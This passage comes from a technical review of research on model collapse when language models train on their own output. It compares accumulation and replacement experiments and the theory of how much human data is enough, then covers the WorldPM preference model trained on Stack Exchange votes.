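With 100 samples and the corrected formula, a typical run has about 36 percent of its variance left after 100 generations, and about a quarter of runs have more than they started with. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, find that the spread of a Gaussian falls to roughly zero when the number of generations is about equal to the number of samples per generation. Larger samples therefore delay this form of collapse in proportion to their size.

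Under the *Nature* paper's theorem, the expected distance between the fitted curve and the original also grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues show that this growth comes from the fitted mean, not the shrinking variance. The mean takes a random step in each generation, which adds σ²/M to its expected squared error. A few extreme runs dominate this average too. In almost every individual run, the variance shrinks fast enough for the mean to settle, though usually at the wrong value.

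*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) favors defining collapse by what happens in a single run with probability 1, because developers of large models cannot afford to train many parallel sequences of models and average over them. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, proves that the simple models do collapse in this stronger sense unless the amount of data grows fast enough or earlier data remain in use.

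### How rare content disappears

The same sampling noise affects words and facts, even though most text does not follow a bell curve. If a word has probability q, a sample of M words misses it with probability (1 − q)^M. A sample of 1,000 words therefore has about a 37 percent chance of missing a word that makes up one in 1,000. If the next model copies the frequencies in its sample, it gives a missing word a probability of zero. The word then cannot appear in that model's output, so no later generation can learn it.

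A word that survives the first sample can still disappear later, because its frequency changes by chance in each generation. In this example, the word has about a 53 percent chance of disappearing within two samples and an 84 percent chance within ten. A word that makes up one in 50 words of the text, with about 20 expected uses per sample, has about a 3 percent chance of disappearing within ten. If the process continues long enough, a single word makes up the whole text, and each word's chance of being the one that remains equals its original frequency.

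Le tested this mechanism with trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. The models trained on 30,000 tokens from either Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or Melville's *Moby-Dick*, and each generation replaced the last. After twelve generations, the Darwin training text retained 20 percent of its original coverage of rare words, and the Melville text retained 18 percent. Le also calculated how many rare words would survive if chance sampling were the only cause of loss. The calculation matched the trigram results to within 3 percentage points at every generation.

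After ten generations with no new human text, OPT-125m kept 59 percent of its rare-word coverage, compared with the 33 percent expected if words were lost by chance alone. Unlike a table of frequencies, a neural network gives some probability to words missing from its latest training data. Each generation of Le's models also started from Meta's pretrained version, which had already learned many rare words from human text.

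### Eight definitions of collapse

Whether the *Nature* experiment shows collapse depends on the definition of collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. The definitions were often unstated, and some papers used several. The table compares these definitions with the OPT-125m results from training without the original data.

| Definition of collapse | OPT-125m without original data |
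|---|---|
| A catastrophic rise in average error on real data | Depends on what counts as catastrophic |
| Any rise in average error | Yes |
| Average error that grows without limit | No sign of it in nine generations |
| Variety that shrinks toward zero | Output moves toward probable text, but not to a single point |
| A change in how much performance improves with more data | Not tested |
| Distinct kinds of content vanish or blend together | Not measured directly |
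| Rare content vanishes | Suggested by the shift toward probable text |
| The model produces content unlike any real data | Yes |

Schaeffer and colleagues interpret the result for rare content differently, counting the shift toward text that the first model found probable as evidence against collapse under that definition. But if more of the output is highly probable, less of it can be moderately rare, which is what early collapse would look like. The new, extremely improbable passages don't make up for this, since they appear to be errors rather than rare facts. A direct count of surviving names or facts would have been better evidence.

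Schaeffer and colleagues also criticize the work for moving between definitions. The 2023 version of the paper described late collapse as models blending different kinds of content, but its theorem concerned average distance, which grows for a reason other than blending. The *Nature* version partly addresses this criticism. It describes late collapse as convergence to an unfamiliar distribution, often with reduced variance, and its theorem covers variance directly. However, the language models in the experiment did not reach this stage.

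The disagreement affects how researchers read other experiments. In one study of image generators, error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but another team took the leveling off in the same graph as evidence that collapse had been avoided. In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues still describe the evidence on language models as fragmented, partly because studies measure collapse in different ways.

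### How close this is to real training

Schaeffer and colleagues' strongest objection is to the assumption that model output replaces earlier training data, since the existing web remains available and new models do not learn only from their predecessors. They expect model output to accumulate alongside human text, and they cite experiments and proofs in which average error then stays bounded. They also expect developers to keep using more data and filtering it better. They therefore predict that average error will neither rise catastrophically nor grow without limit.

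However, developers do replace some data, since deduplication like Olmo 3's can drop a human original and keep a chatbot's revision. Developers also select from the available text, and a rare fact can disappear from the selection even if the page is still online. Schaeffer and colleagues write that test error seems to stabilize when models train on a fixed-size sample of an accumulating collection, but that nobody has proved it must.

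They also argue that collapse would take far too long to matter. If each generation copies the frequencies in its sample, the expected time until a single outcome remains is proportional to the number of samples times the entropy (a measure of variety) of the original data. They calculate that with around a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse.

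That calculation is a poor guide to rare content, which disappears much earlier. Suresh and colleagues find that the time a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original corpus. A fact on two or three pages can disappear within a few generations of replacement, however large the rest of the corpus is. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that rare content will be lost and say only that it is unclear how much will be lost and how fast. They disagree with the *Nature* paper mostly about whether models will become useless.

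The small size of OPT-125m is another reason for caution, though it is unclear whether larger models would collapse more or less. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, estimate that leading models have on the order of trillions of parameters and train on about a million times more text than WikiText-2 contains. They ran a similar experiment with a 350-million-parameter version of OPT, which started out better than OPT-125m but then collapsed more strongly when a single model was trained repeatedly on its own output. The step from 125 to 350 million parameters is too small to predict how a model thousands of times larger would behave, but the result gives no reason to assume that size protects against collapse.

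The *Nature* paper is also unclear about which model each generation starts from, which affects the outcome. It says that each training cycle starts from a pretrained model, but also that the best-performing model becomes the base for later generations. Restarting from Meta's pretrained model would restore whatever that model learned from human-written text, while continuing from the previous generation's model could gradually lose it.

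Le compared the two procedures on abstracts of research papers written after OPT-125m's pretraining, with 30 percent new human text in each generation. Models that restarted from the base model gave rare words about 62 percent as much probability as a model trained only on human text did. Models that continued from their predecessors gave them 44 percent as much, and were still getting worse. *SIGMA* (2026), which used a mixture of real and generated text, also found only a mild, steady narrowing of output over 50 generations when each generation restarted from the same base model.

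According to Schaeffer and colleagues, developers of leading models generally pretrain new ones from scratch, so neither procedure matches how those developers train. A model trained from scratch gets nothing from its predecessors' weights, and the human text in its training data is its only source of human knowledge.

Shumailov and colleagues also fed back everything their models wrote, including nonsense about jackrabbits, whereas people who publish chatbot text usually discard obvious nonsense. That should remove many of the improbable errors. But people may also keep the answers that look most familiar, and Le's test with probable text shows how much variety this kind of selection can remove. The *Nature* experiment is therefore much stronger evidence for the mechanism, in which repeated copying loses rare content and adds errors, than for a forecast about models trained on the web.

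### Facts lost while the prose stays fluent

Later work describes a form of collapse that would be harder to spot than the jackrabbit passage suggests. In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) summarize studies of image and language models, mostly from 2023 to 2025. When language models are retrained on their own text, probability concentrates on fewer tokens, the number of distinct phrases falls, rare names appear less often, and the output becomes formulaic. Xie and Hu report that performance on rare items declines early, and that cautious generation settings, which exclude improbable words, make this worse.

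*Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* (Keisha, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-stage process in which factual accuracy declines while the writing remains fluent, so that answers become "confidently wrong". The timing of this process depended heavily on the format of the models' instructions, so an evaluation that uses only one format could miss the problem or exaggerate it.

Average perplexity is a poor way to detect such losses because common words and grammar make up most of the text and so determine most of the score. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a particular rare fact, and a model's probability for the correct token falls from 10 percent to 0.01 percent. The model has effectively lost the fact, but if nothing else changes, its perplexity rises only from 34 to about 34.02.

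Le measured the loss of facts directly by inventing 2,000 people and assigning each to one of 50 cities. The training text mentioned the 200 most prominent people hundreds of times and the 1,000 most obscure about once each. Because the people were fictional, OPT-125m could not have learned about them beforehand. Models trained only on new, accurate text named the right city for about 55 percent of the people. When 70 percent of each generation's text came from the previous model, and each generation restarted from the pretrained version, accuracy fell to 19 percent. Le did not measure fluency in this test and always took the model's most probable city as its answer, so the result shows that knowledge was lost but not whether the models were confident in their wrong answers.

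Continuing from the previous generation's weights helped as long as the facts stayed the same. With the same mix of text, these models reached 65 percent accuracy, since each one added new facts to those it had inherited. But when 40 percent of the people moved to another city between generations, accuracy fell to 28 percent, and the models named a previous city for 21 percent of the people. Models that restarted gave such outdated answers for 8 percent, and those trained only on current text did so for at most 3 percent. Copying can therefore preserve outdated facts, which a test of vocabulary or variety would not detect.

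## Keeping the original data: the accumulation experiments and their conditions

In the *Nature* experiment, each generation's text replaced the text before it. Developers can instead keep the original data and add the models' output to it, which is called accumulation. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches. Their language models got steadily worse under replacement but not under accumulation. They also proved, for a simple statistical model, that the error under accumulation stays below a fixed limit however many generations follow.

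The ceiling on error depends on several conditions, and the open web meets only some of them. This ceiling can also be much higher than the error of a model trained on the same amount of human data.

### Children's stories, kept or replaced

Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. The models were a version of GPT-2 with 9 million parameters and versions of Llama 2 with 12, 42 and 125 million. After training, each model wrote a new collection as large as the original. The next model was then trained from scratch, either on only the newest collection (replacement) or on the original stories plus everything the earlier models had written (accumulation).

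The researchers measured cross-entropy loss, the logarithm of perplexity, on stories from the original collection that they had kept out of training. A loss of 1.82 corresponds to a perplexity of about 6.2.

| Model | First generation | Fourth, accumulation | Fourth, replacement | Tenth, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
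| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | not reported |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | not reported |
| Llama 2, 125 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not reported |

At temperature 1, a language model draws words with the probabilities it has learned, and lower temperatures favor probable words more strongly. After ten generations of replacement, GPT-2's perplexity was about 18 at temperature 1 and about 19,000 at temperature 0.3. Under accumulation, the loss fell slightly at both temperatures.

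Accumulation also gives later models more text, which could explain the difference. To test this, the researchers ran replacement with a generated collection that grew as fast as the accumulated one. GPT-2's loss still rose to 2.18 by the fourth generation, so more text alone does not protect a model.

More training probably explains why the loss fell under accumulation. Each model made only one pass through its data, and the fourth model had four times as much data as the first. In a run with a fifth of the stories, the first model's loss was 2.56. Adding three generated collections lowered it to 2.28, but making three passes over the original stories instead lowered it more, to 1.99.

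The experiment is a limited test of what happens to human text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the TinyStories collection, so even the "real" data came from models. Children's stories also contain few rare facts that could disappear. The paper tabulates losses under accumulation only for the fourth generation, when a quarter of the training text was still original.

Results for other kinds of data were mixed. Under accumulation, error stayed roughly constant for models that generate the shapes of molecules but rose for a model that generates faces, though much more slowly than under replacement. The generated faces also stopped showing glasses and accessories. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also discuss an earlier image experiment by another team in which accumulation failed. In that experiment, each round seems to have added twice as much generated data as all the data collected before it.

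### Why the error stops growing

The proof uses linear regression, which predicts a number y from d inputs x. The true relationship is y = x·w* + noise, where w* is a list of d weights and the noise has variance σ². The first model estimates the weights from T real examples. It then generates new y values for the same inputs, with fresh noise, and the next model learns from those.

Let ŵₙ be the weights of the nth model, and let eₙ be the estimation error that the noise in the nth batch causes. A model that trains only on the newest batch recovers its predecessor's weights plus a new error:

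$$\hat w_n = \hat w_{n-1} + e_n = w^* + e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_n$$

The errors are independent and equally large on average, so after n generations the expected squared error is n times the first model's.

Under accumulation, the nth model's weights are the average of what it would have learned from each of the n batches separately. The first n − 1 of these estimates average ŵₙ₋₁, because that is how the previous model got its weights. The estimate from the newest batch is ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ. Therefore:

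$$\hat w_n = \frac{(n-1)\,\hat w_{n-1} + (\hat w_{n-1} + e_n)}{n} = \hat w_{n-1} + \frac{e_n}{n}$$

Each new error enters at 1/n of its size, which contributes 1/n² to the squared error. If the inputs are independent and follow a standard bell curve, the expected test errors are:

$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\, n, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} < \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

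The table gives these errors as multiples of the first model's error. It also shows replacement with a growing generated dataset, where the multiple is the sum of 1/i, and training on n batches of real data, whose errors average out.

| Generation | Replacement | Replacement, growing dataset | Accumulation | Real data only, same amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.08 | 1.42 | 0.25 |
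| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 | 0.01 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.64 | 0 |

### Bounded error and clean-data error

By the tenth generation, accumulation has kept the error to 1.55 times its starting value. Ten batches of real data would have reduced it to a tenth of its starting value, so the error is about 15 times as high as it could have been with the same amount of data. In this example, the developer would have done best to stop after the first batch, because generated batches contain no new information about the true weights.

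Whether this counts as collapse depends on the standard. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error grows without limit. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, compare the error with the error that the same amount of clean data would have produced, and call it collapse if that ratio grows without limit. In the regression example, the ratio is about 15 after ten generations and 163 after a hundred. Accumulation that continued forever would therefore count as collapse only under the second standard. The first standard is enough to rule out useless models, but developers who collect more data to improve a model need the second.

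Average loss on the original kind of text can also stay low when most of a model's output has changed. Suppose a model perfectly learns a mixture in which a quarter of the stories are original and the rest are generated. It gives every original story at least a quarter of the probability that a perfect model of the originals would. Over a 200-token story, this raises the loss by at most 0.007 per token, yet three-quarters of what the model writes will resemble the generated stories. Similarly, the face model could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph that had them, but it rarely generated faces with glasses.

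Category counts can also miss losses. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image models on small, fixed numbers of real and generated clothing images, with random disturbances added to some of the generated ones. After six rounds, a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their original share and less typical images had replaced them.

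### How much human text is enough

Gerstgrasser and colleagues added no new human data after the first generation, and they describe their setting as in some sense "maximally pessimistic". People keep writing on the real web, which is why much of the later theory is about how much new or retained human data a model needs.

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, studied a developer who keeps a fixed set of real data and adds output from the latest model in each round. They proved that the models stay close to the best achievable one if the first model is accurate enough and the share of real data is high enough. The first model must be accurate because the proof covers only small deviations, which shrink from round to round. Barzilai and Shamir (2025) note in *When Models Don't Collapse* that the proof requires most of the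 data in each round to be real. This requirement may be stricter than necessary, since in an experiment with faces, a half-and-half mixture gave images about as good as those from real data alone.

*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) reached a similar conclusion for a simple statistical model of language. Training only on generated text always led to collapse. Training on a mixture of original and generated text kept the model close to the original only if the amount of generated text was limited.

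These results concern a share that stays high. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, found exactly how fast the human share can fall. In their model, the developer repeatedly fits a bell curve to a growing pool of data. Each new batch mixes real samples with samples from the current curve, and the developer cannot tell them apart. The fitted curve approaches the true one if, and only if, this sum grows without limit:

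$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (\text{real share of batch } t)\times\frac{\text{size of batch } t}{\text{size of the pool after adding it}}$$

Each term is the new real data as a fraction of the whole pool. If all batches are the same size, the second factor is roughly 1/t. A constant real share of 10 percent then gives 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...), which grows without limit, so the error eventually vanishes. The error also vanishes if the real share falls as slowly as 1/log t. If the share falls like 1/√t, the sum is finite and some error remains.

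However, this can take a long time when models produce most of the new data. If they produce less than half of each new batch, the squared error of the estimated mean falls in inverse proportion to the size of the pool, as it would with clean data, though from a higher level. Above half, it falls much more slowly. Halving the squared error takes a pool four times as large if models produce 75 percent of new data, 32 times as large at 90 percent, and about 10¹⁵ times as large at 99 percent. The proof covers only the mean, but simulations gave the same pattern for the spread.

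Measured shares of AI-generated text among new web pages, from 35 to 50 percent, are at or below this turning point. The comparison is loose because web text is far more complicated than a bell curve. Turgeman and Tirer also trained image generators on mixtures of real and generated images. At every generated share below 100 percent, image quality rose above that of the first round. At high shares, however, it eventually stopped improving, which their theory does not predict.

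### When models favor common content

The bell-curve theorem assumes that each model samples faithfully from what it has learned. People often run language models at a lower temperature, which makes common content more common, and *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* finds that biased estimates speed up collapse. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, include temperature in their analysis. They describe a model as a list θ of probabilities for different outcomes. If training is perfect, the list changes over time as follows:

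$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \tau(\theta) - \theta + \mu(\theta_0 - \theta)$$

Here τ(θ) is what the model generates after the temperature adjustment, θ₀ is the human distribution, and μ is the ratio of human to generated text in new data. At temperature 1, τ(θ) equals θ, so the first two terms cancel, and any positive amount of human text eventually restores the human distribution.

At a lower temperature, a steady supply of human text keeps a rare outcome from vanishing but leaves it permanently rarer than it is in human text. For example, an outcome might make up 1 percent of human text, with a single common outcome making up the rest. At temperature 0.5, with equal amounts of human and generated text, the equation settles where the rare outcome has a probability of about 0.5 percent. With three parts generated text to one part human, it settles at about 0.25 percent.

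Marchi and colleagues use this equation to derive a ratio of human to generated text that guarantees a model stays close to its equilibrium. An earlier version of the guarantee used Euclidean distance, which is misleading when there are many outcomes. Two distributions that spread their probability evenly over separate halves of 10,000 outcomes do not overlap, yet their Euclidean distance is only 0.02. The new version uses the Fisher-Rao distance, which is at its maximum of π/2 for such a pair, however many outcomes there are.

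At temperature 1 with perfect training, if the rarest outcome has a probability of one in 1,000, the theorem's ratio is more than two million human items per generated one. Yet the equation shows that any positive ratio would be enough in that case. Marchi and colleagues present their result as the minimum rate of human data required, but the theorem proves only that the ratio is sufficient, so a lower ratio does not imply collapse.

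### A fixed training budget

Under full accumulation, the tenth model trains on ten times as much data as the first. Gerstgrasser and colleagues defend this growth by pointing to the Llama models, whose training data grew from 1.4 trillion tokens to 2 trillion and then 15 trillion. But computing power limits how much of the accumulated data any developer can use.

In *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024), Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues studied the case in which data accumulate but each model trains on a sample of constant size. Performance declined slowly instead of deteriorating out of control. Rare content can still be lost, because the human share of the sample shrinks as the pool grows. If every generation adds a batch as large as the original and nobody adds human text, the tenth model's sample is 10 percent human. A fact that appeared 20 times in the first model's training data would appear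 about twice in the human part of the tenth model's data, and could easily be missing altogether.

### When keeping everything still fails

Even full accumulation fails for some kinds of models. Barzilai and Shamir studied maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, in a setup that starts with n real samples and adds n more from the latest model in each generation. Under certain conditions, however, all the models stay close to the truth with high probability, even as the real share of the data approaches zero. For this to hold, n has to grow only as fast as a power of the logarithm of the number of generations.

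The conditions require a model's output probabilities to vary smoothly with its parameters, all models to assign nonzero probability to the same outcomes, and every parameter to affect the output enough that its value can be estimated from the data. Barzilai and Shamir think that neural networks mostly satisfy these conditions, at least approximately. The last condition is doubtful for large networks, which usually have many parameter combinations that produce nearly the same output.

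Without such conditions, accumulation can fail almost immediately. Barzilai and Shamir constructed a family of models in which the first generation is excellent but the second has a substantial chance of being bad, even though the original data are still in the training set. This mathematical construction does not resemble a language model. It disproves the claim that keeping the original data always prevents collapse, but it does not show that accumulation fails in practice.

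Collapse can also spread from one model to another. Wu and colleagues represent models as points in a network, with an arrow from each model to those that learn from its output. Human data, or a model that nobody updates, serves as a stable source. In their analysis, a model collapses if it learns, directly or through others, from any model that no stable source reaches. For example, three models that train only on one another's output will collapse. A fourth model that trains on one of them collapses too, even if most of its data are human. The theorem assumes that every source supplies at least a fixed share of a model's data in every round, so it does not cover a bad source whose share shrinks toward zero.

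Selecting variables before training can also cause problems. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, studied statistical procedures that choose which variables to use before fitting a model. If generated labels make a relevant variable look unimportant, the procedure discards it, and later training cannot recover it. Accumulation helps only if relevant variables still rank above irrelevant ones in the combined data. More data make the ranking more precise but cannot correct a wrong one. Developers who filter web pages face a similar risk.

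### How 1 percent can be too much

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports the most pessimistic result. It shows that for a type of regression, even 1 percent synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. Larger models can make the problem worse, although once a model is large enough to fit its training data exactly, increasing its size further may reduce the harm without eliminating it.

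The reason is easiest to see with an average. Suppose 99 percent of the data come from the true distribution and 1 percent from a source whose average is off by one standard deviation. The combined average is off by 0.01 standard deviations, however many samples there are. With 10,000 samples, the random error is equally large, so the contamination doubles the squared error. With a million samples, the random error falls to 0.001 standard deviations but the bias stays the same, so the squared error is about 100 times what clean data would give.

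This seems to contradict Turgeman and Tirer, who find that a small share of generated data does no lasting harm, but the generated data come from different sources. In Turgeman and Tirer's model, each generated sample comes from the latest fitted curve, so the samples become more accurate as the pool grows. Dohmatob and colleagues study a single round of training in which the synthetic source differs from the real one and does not improve with more data.

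The web contains both kinds of error. Newer models make fewer factual mistakes than those of 2023, although pages from 2023 may keep their mistakes for as long as they are online. Differences in style and judgment are more persistent, because developers deliberately train chatbots on preference pairs to write differently from the average web page. Collecting more web pages will not remove that difference, so it acts as a fixed bias if the goal is to reproduce human writing.

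### Synthetic text added on purpose

Developers also deliberately add model-written text to pretraining data, and large experiments show that this can help. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports on more than 1,000 language models trained on different mixtures. The synthetic text included existing web pages rephrased by a model and textbook-style text that a model wrote without a source page.

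With large amounts of training data, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. The best share of rephrased text was usually around 30 percent. Textbook-style text gave notably worse results on many kinds of test text, especially with little training data.

These results count against the idea that any synthetic text does serious harm at the scales developers use now. They are compatible with the regression result if rephrased text has only a small bias, or if the models were not yet accurate enough for the bias to matter. But the experiment covers a single round of training, so it does not show what happens when the resulting models rephrase the next generation's data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested several generations, but only with tiny models.

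Web crawls contain both kinds of AI text. A page that somebody wrote and then polished with a chatbot resembles rephrased text, while an article generated from a headline resembles the textbook-style material. Crawl studies that only count AI pages do not measure the proportion of each kind. Developers who rephrase pages on purpose also choose the model, the instructions and the share of rephrased text in the mixture, but they control none of these for the AI text already in a crawl.

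### Which conditions the open web meets

The web meets the conditions about the supply of human text better than those about the quality of generated text. Old crawls are still available, and by most estimates people still write at least half of new pages. However, chatbot text is not a faithful sample of human writing, and people filter it further before publishing it.

| Result | Main condition | Does the open web meet it? |
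|---|---|---|
| Bounded error in regression (Gerstgrasser and colleagues) | Developers keep all earlier data, and generated data have only random errors | Partly. Old crawls survive, but filters drop some originals and chatbot errors are not random |
| Stability near a good model (Bertrand and colleagues) | An accurate first model and mostly real data in every round | Probably, at current AI shares |
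| Slow decline on a fixed budget (Kazdan and colleagues) | Each model samples from a pool that keeps the original data | Mostly, though developers select pages instead of sampling at random |
| Accuracy as the real share vanishes (Barzilai and Shamir) | Smooth models whose parameters the data can reveal | Unknown for large networks |
| Error that falls to zero (Turgeman and Tirer) | New human data keep arriving fast enough, and models sample faithfully | The first part for now, but not the second |
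| Closeness in Fisher-Rao distance (Marchi and colleagues) | A very high ratio of human to generated text | No, but the condition is probably much stricter than necessary |
| No collapse in a network (Wu and colleagues) | No model learns from a group that is cut off from stable sources | Probably, since major models train on human text |
| More data keep helping (Dohmatob and colleagues) | No synthetic data with a lasting bias | No, if human writing is the standard |

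## WorldPM: a preference model trained on 15 million pairs of forum answers

Experiments on recursive training test how well a model reproduces human writing. Developers can also use the web to teach a model which of two answers readers liked better. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, did this on a large scale. They trained reward models on about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, with the forum's votes as labels. (The name is short for world preference modeling.)

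The researchers, most of them from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that more votes made the models better at spotting flawed answers. More votes also made the larger models better at recognizing correct answers. More votes did not make the models better at predicting which chatbot answers people or model judges would prefer.

### Turning votes into pairs

Askell and colleagues developed the basic method in 2021. They gave each Stack Exchange answer a score based on its upvotes:

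$$\text{score} = \text{round}\big(\log_2(1+\text{upvotes})\big) + \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the asker accepted the answer}\\0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Answers with a negative vote count got −1. The other scores were logarithmic, which compressed differences between popular answers. An answer with no upvotes scored 0 and an answer with one upvote scored 1, while every answer with 11 to 21 upvotes scored 4. Acceptance by the asker added about as much as doubling the votes. The researchers then sampled two answers to the same question with different scores and labeled the higher-scoring one as better.

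This produced 5.8 million training pairs. Another 1.1 million came from Reddit threads that differed only in the last comment. The researchers left out comments from bots, but this would not catch chatbot answers that people post under their own names. For the remaining 1.4 million pairs, they took sections of Wikipedia articles that editors had restored after suspected vandalism and labeled the restored version as better.

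A ranking by forum popularity can conflict with the preferences a developer later wants to teach. Askell and colleagues therefore attached the word GOOD or BAD to each answer and trained the model to score the right label above the wrong one. With 500 pairs from a later task, this method gave accuracy on that task about 5 percentage points higher, on average, than training on the ranking itself. They suspected that a model trained on the full ranking has to unlearn part of it when new labels rank answers differently.

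Another experiment replaced the worse comment in each Reddit pair with text from a language model. This helped most on a test in which models had written all the wrong answers. The altered pairs always label the human text as better, so a reward model can learn to recognize machine writing without learning much about quality.

*LLUMI* (2026) uses the same technique on a much smaller scale for a model that replies to posts in Reddit's mental health communities. In some of its 4,390 vote-based pairs, a top-voted human comment is automatically ranked above a model's reply that no reader had voted on.

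Wang and colleagues used a simpler score. They subtracted downvotes from upvotes and counted acceptance as one extra upvote. They then paired answers to the same question at random, provided their totals differed. In one training example, someone asks where a beginning web developer can find freelance work, and the preferred answer has 11 votes while the other has 8.

The researchers then trained the reward models on these pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. Most questions on the forum have only one answer, so they supply no pairs.

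### Why the researchers chose Stack Exchange

Wang and colleagues first compared three forums by training a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on 800,000 pairs from each. They then measured how often each copy scored the better answer in a test pair higher than the worse one. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Source of training pairs | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Choices by Chatbot Arena users |
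|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 84.4% | 72.5% | 62.8% |
| Reddit | 77.0% | 60.7% | 55.1% |
| Quora | 69.0% | 60.9% | 60.2% |
| Stack Exchange's math site only | 83.3% | 75.0% | 62.9% |

RewardBench and RM-Bench are collections of test pairs about chat, code, math and safety. Chatbot Arena is a website where people choose between answers from two chatbots. Stack Exchange came first on every test, while the order of Reddit and Quora varied.

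Most surprisingly, votes on answers from the math site predicted people's choices between chatbots about as well as votes from all of Stack Exchange did. Wang and colleagues conclude that preferences transfer across subjects. The transfer is limited, since 63 percent is not far above chance, but it suggests that forum votes reflect some general qualities of a good answer.

### What improved with more votes

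For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues collected as many Stack Exchange pairs as they could and trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. They trained each model on every pair once. They sorted the tests into three groups.

Adversarial tests contain answers that look good but have a planted error, miss the point or leave something out. The loss of all three models on these tests followed a power law as training continued, falling by a similar proportion with each doubling of the data.

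Objective tests, such as code and math problems, have answers that a program or answer key can check. The smallest model did not improve on any of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some harder ones, while the largest improved on all of them. Telling which of two solutions to a difficult problem is correct presumably requires knowledge that the smaller models lack, however many votes they are trained on.

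Subjective tests ask which answer people or a model judge preferred. Here the loss soon leveled off or even rose, at every model size.

The researchers also trained WorldPM further on ordinary preference data, and the benefit of starting from WorldPM was largest when those data were scarce. With a set of about 7,000 pairs, starting from WorldPM raised the largest model's accuracy on RM-Bench's code questions from 60.8 to 69.3 percent. With a different set of about 800,000 pairs, it raised accuracy only from 72.2 to 73.5 percent.

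Finally, they trained a language model, QwQ-32B, with two versions of the company's own reward model, one of which had started from WorldPM.

| In-house test | Without WorldPM | With WorldPM | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 56.6 | 64.5 | 7.9 |
| Following instructions | 61.2 | 66.2 | 5.0 |
| Creative writing | 73.5 | 78.1 | 4.6 |
| Math | 60.1 | 62.4 | 2.3 |
| Open questions | 70.3 | 71.4 | 1.1 |

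The gains of 4 to 8 percent reported in the paper's abstract describe only the first three rows. Those tests follow the method of Arena Hard, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers, so the gains are weaker evidence than higher ratings from human readers would be. The paper gives no error margins for these tests.

### Why the larger models relied less on style

Wang and colleagues suspected that style explained the poor results on subjective tests. They measured style by length and amount of Markdown, the markup for headers, lists and bold text, and calculated how strongly a model's choices correlated with these features.

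At first, the models relied on length and Markdown more than the voters did. They picked the winning answer in 82 percent of the pairs where the longer answer had won, but in only 57 percent of the pairs where the shorter one had won. Longer answers win more often on Stack Exchange, so length helps predict the winner. With more training, accuracy rose steadily on the pairs where the shorter answer had won and stayed about the same on the others. Larger models also relied less on style than smaller ones.

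The paper describes this change as becoming more neutral on style, though the models still had a style preference. Voters mildly prefer longer answers, and the models' stronger preference for length weakened toward that level. A reward model trained on too few votes therefore gives too much weight to the surface features that winning answers share. If chatbots had written many of the winning answers, those features would include the chatbots' habits.

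When Wang and colleagues used WorldPM to pick the best of 256 answers to each question, it picked shorter answers as its training progressed. This works against it on some of the subjective tests, such as Alpaca Eval, whose model judge tends to favor long answers. The largest model got its best result on that test after only 600,000 training pairs. On Arena Hard, where the judge is instructed to value concise answers, results kept improving until about 10 million pairs.

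But style is not the whole explanation. One subjective test, HelpSteer2, uses ratings from trained annotators who followed detailed guidelines. Correcting for style barely changed its results, and training on more forum votes still did not help. Wang and colleagues leave the reason open, but Stack Exchange voters may want something different from an answer than people who rate chatbots do.

### What a vote measures besides quality

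A vote total also depends on how many people saw the answer. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) note in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* that an answer's position and presentation influence votes, and that popularity itself attracts more votes.

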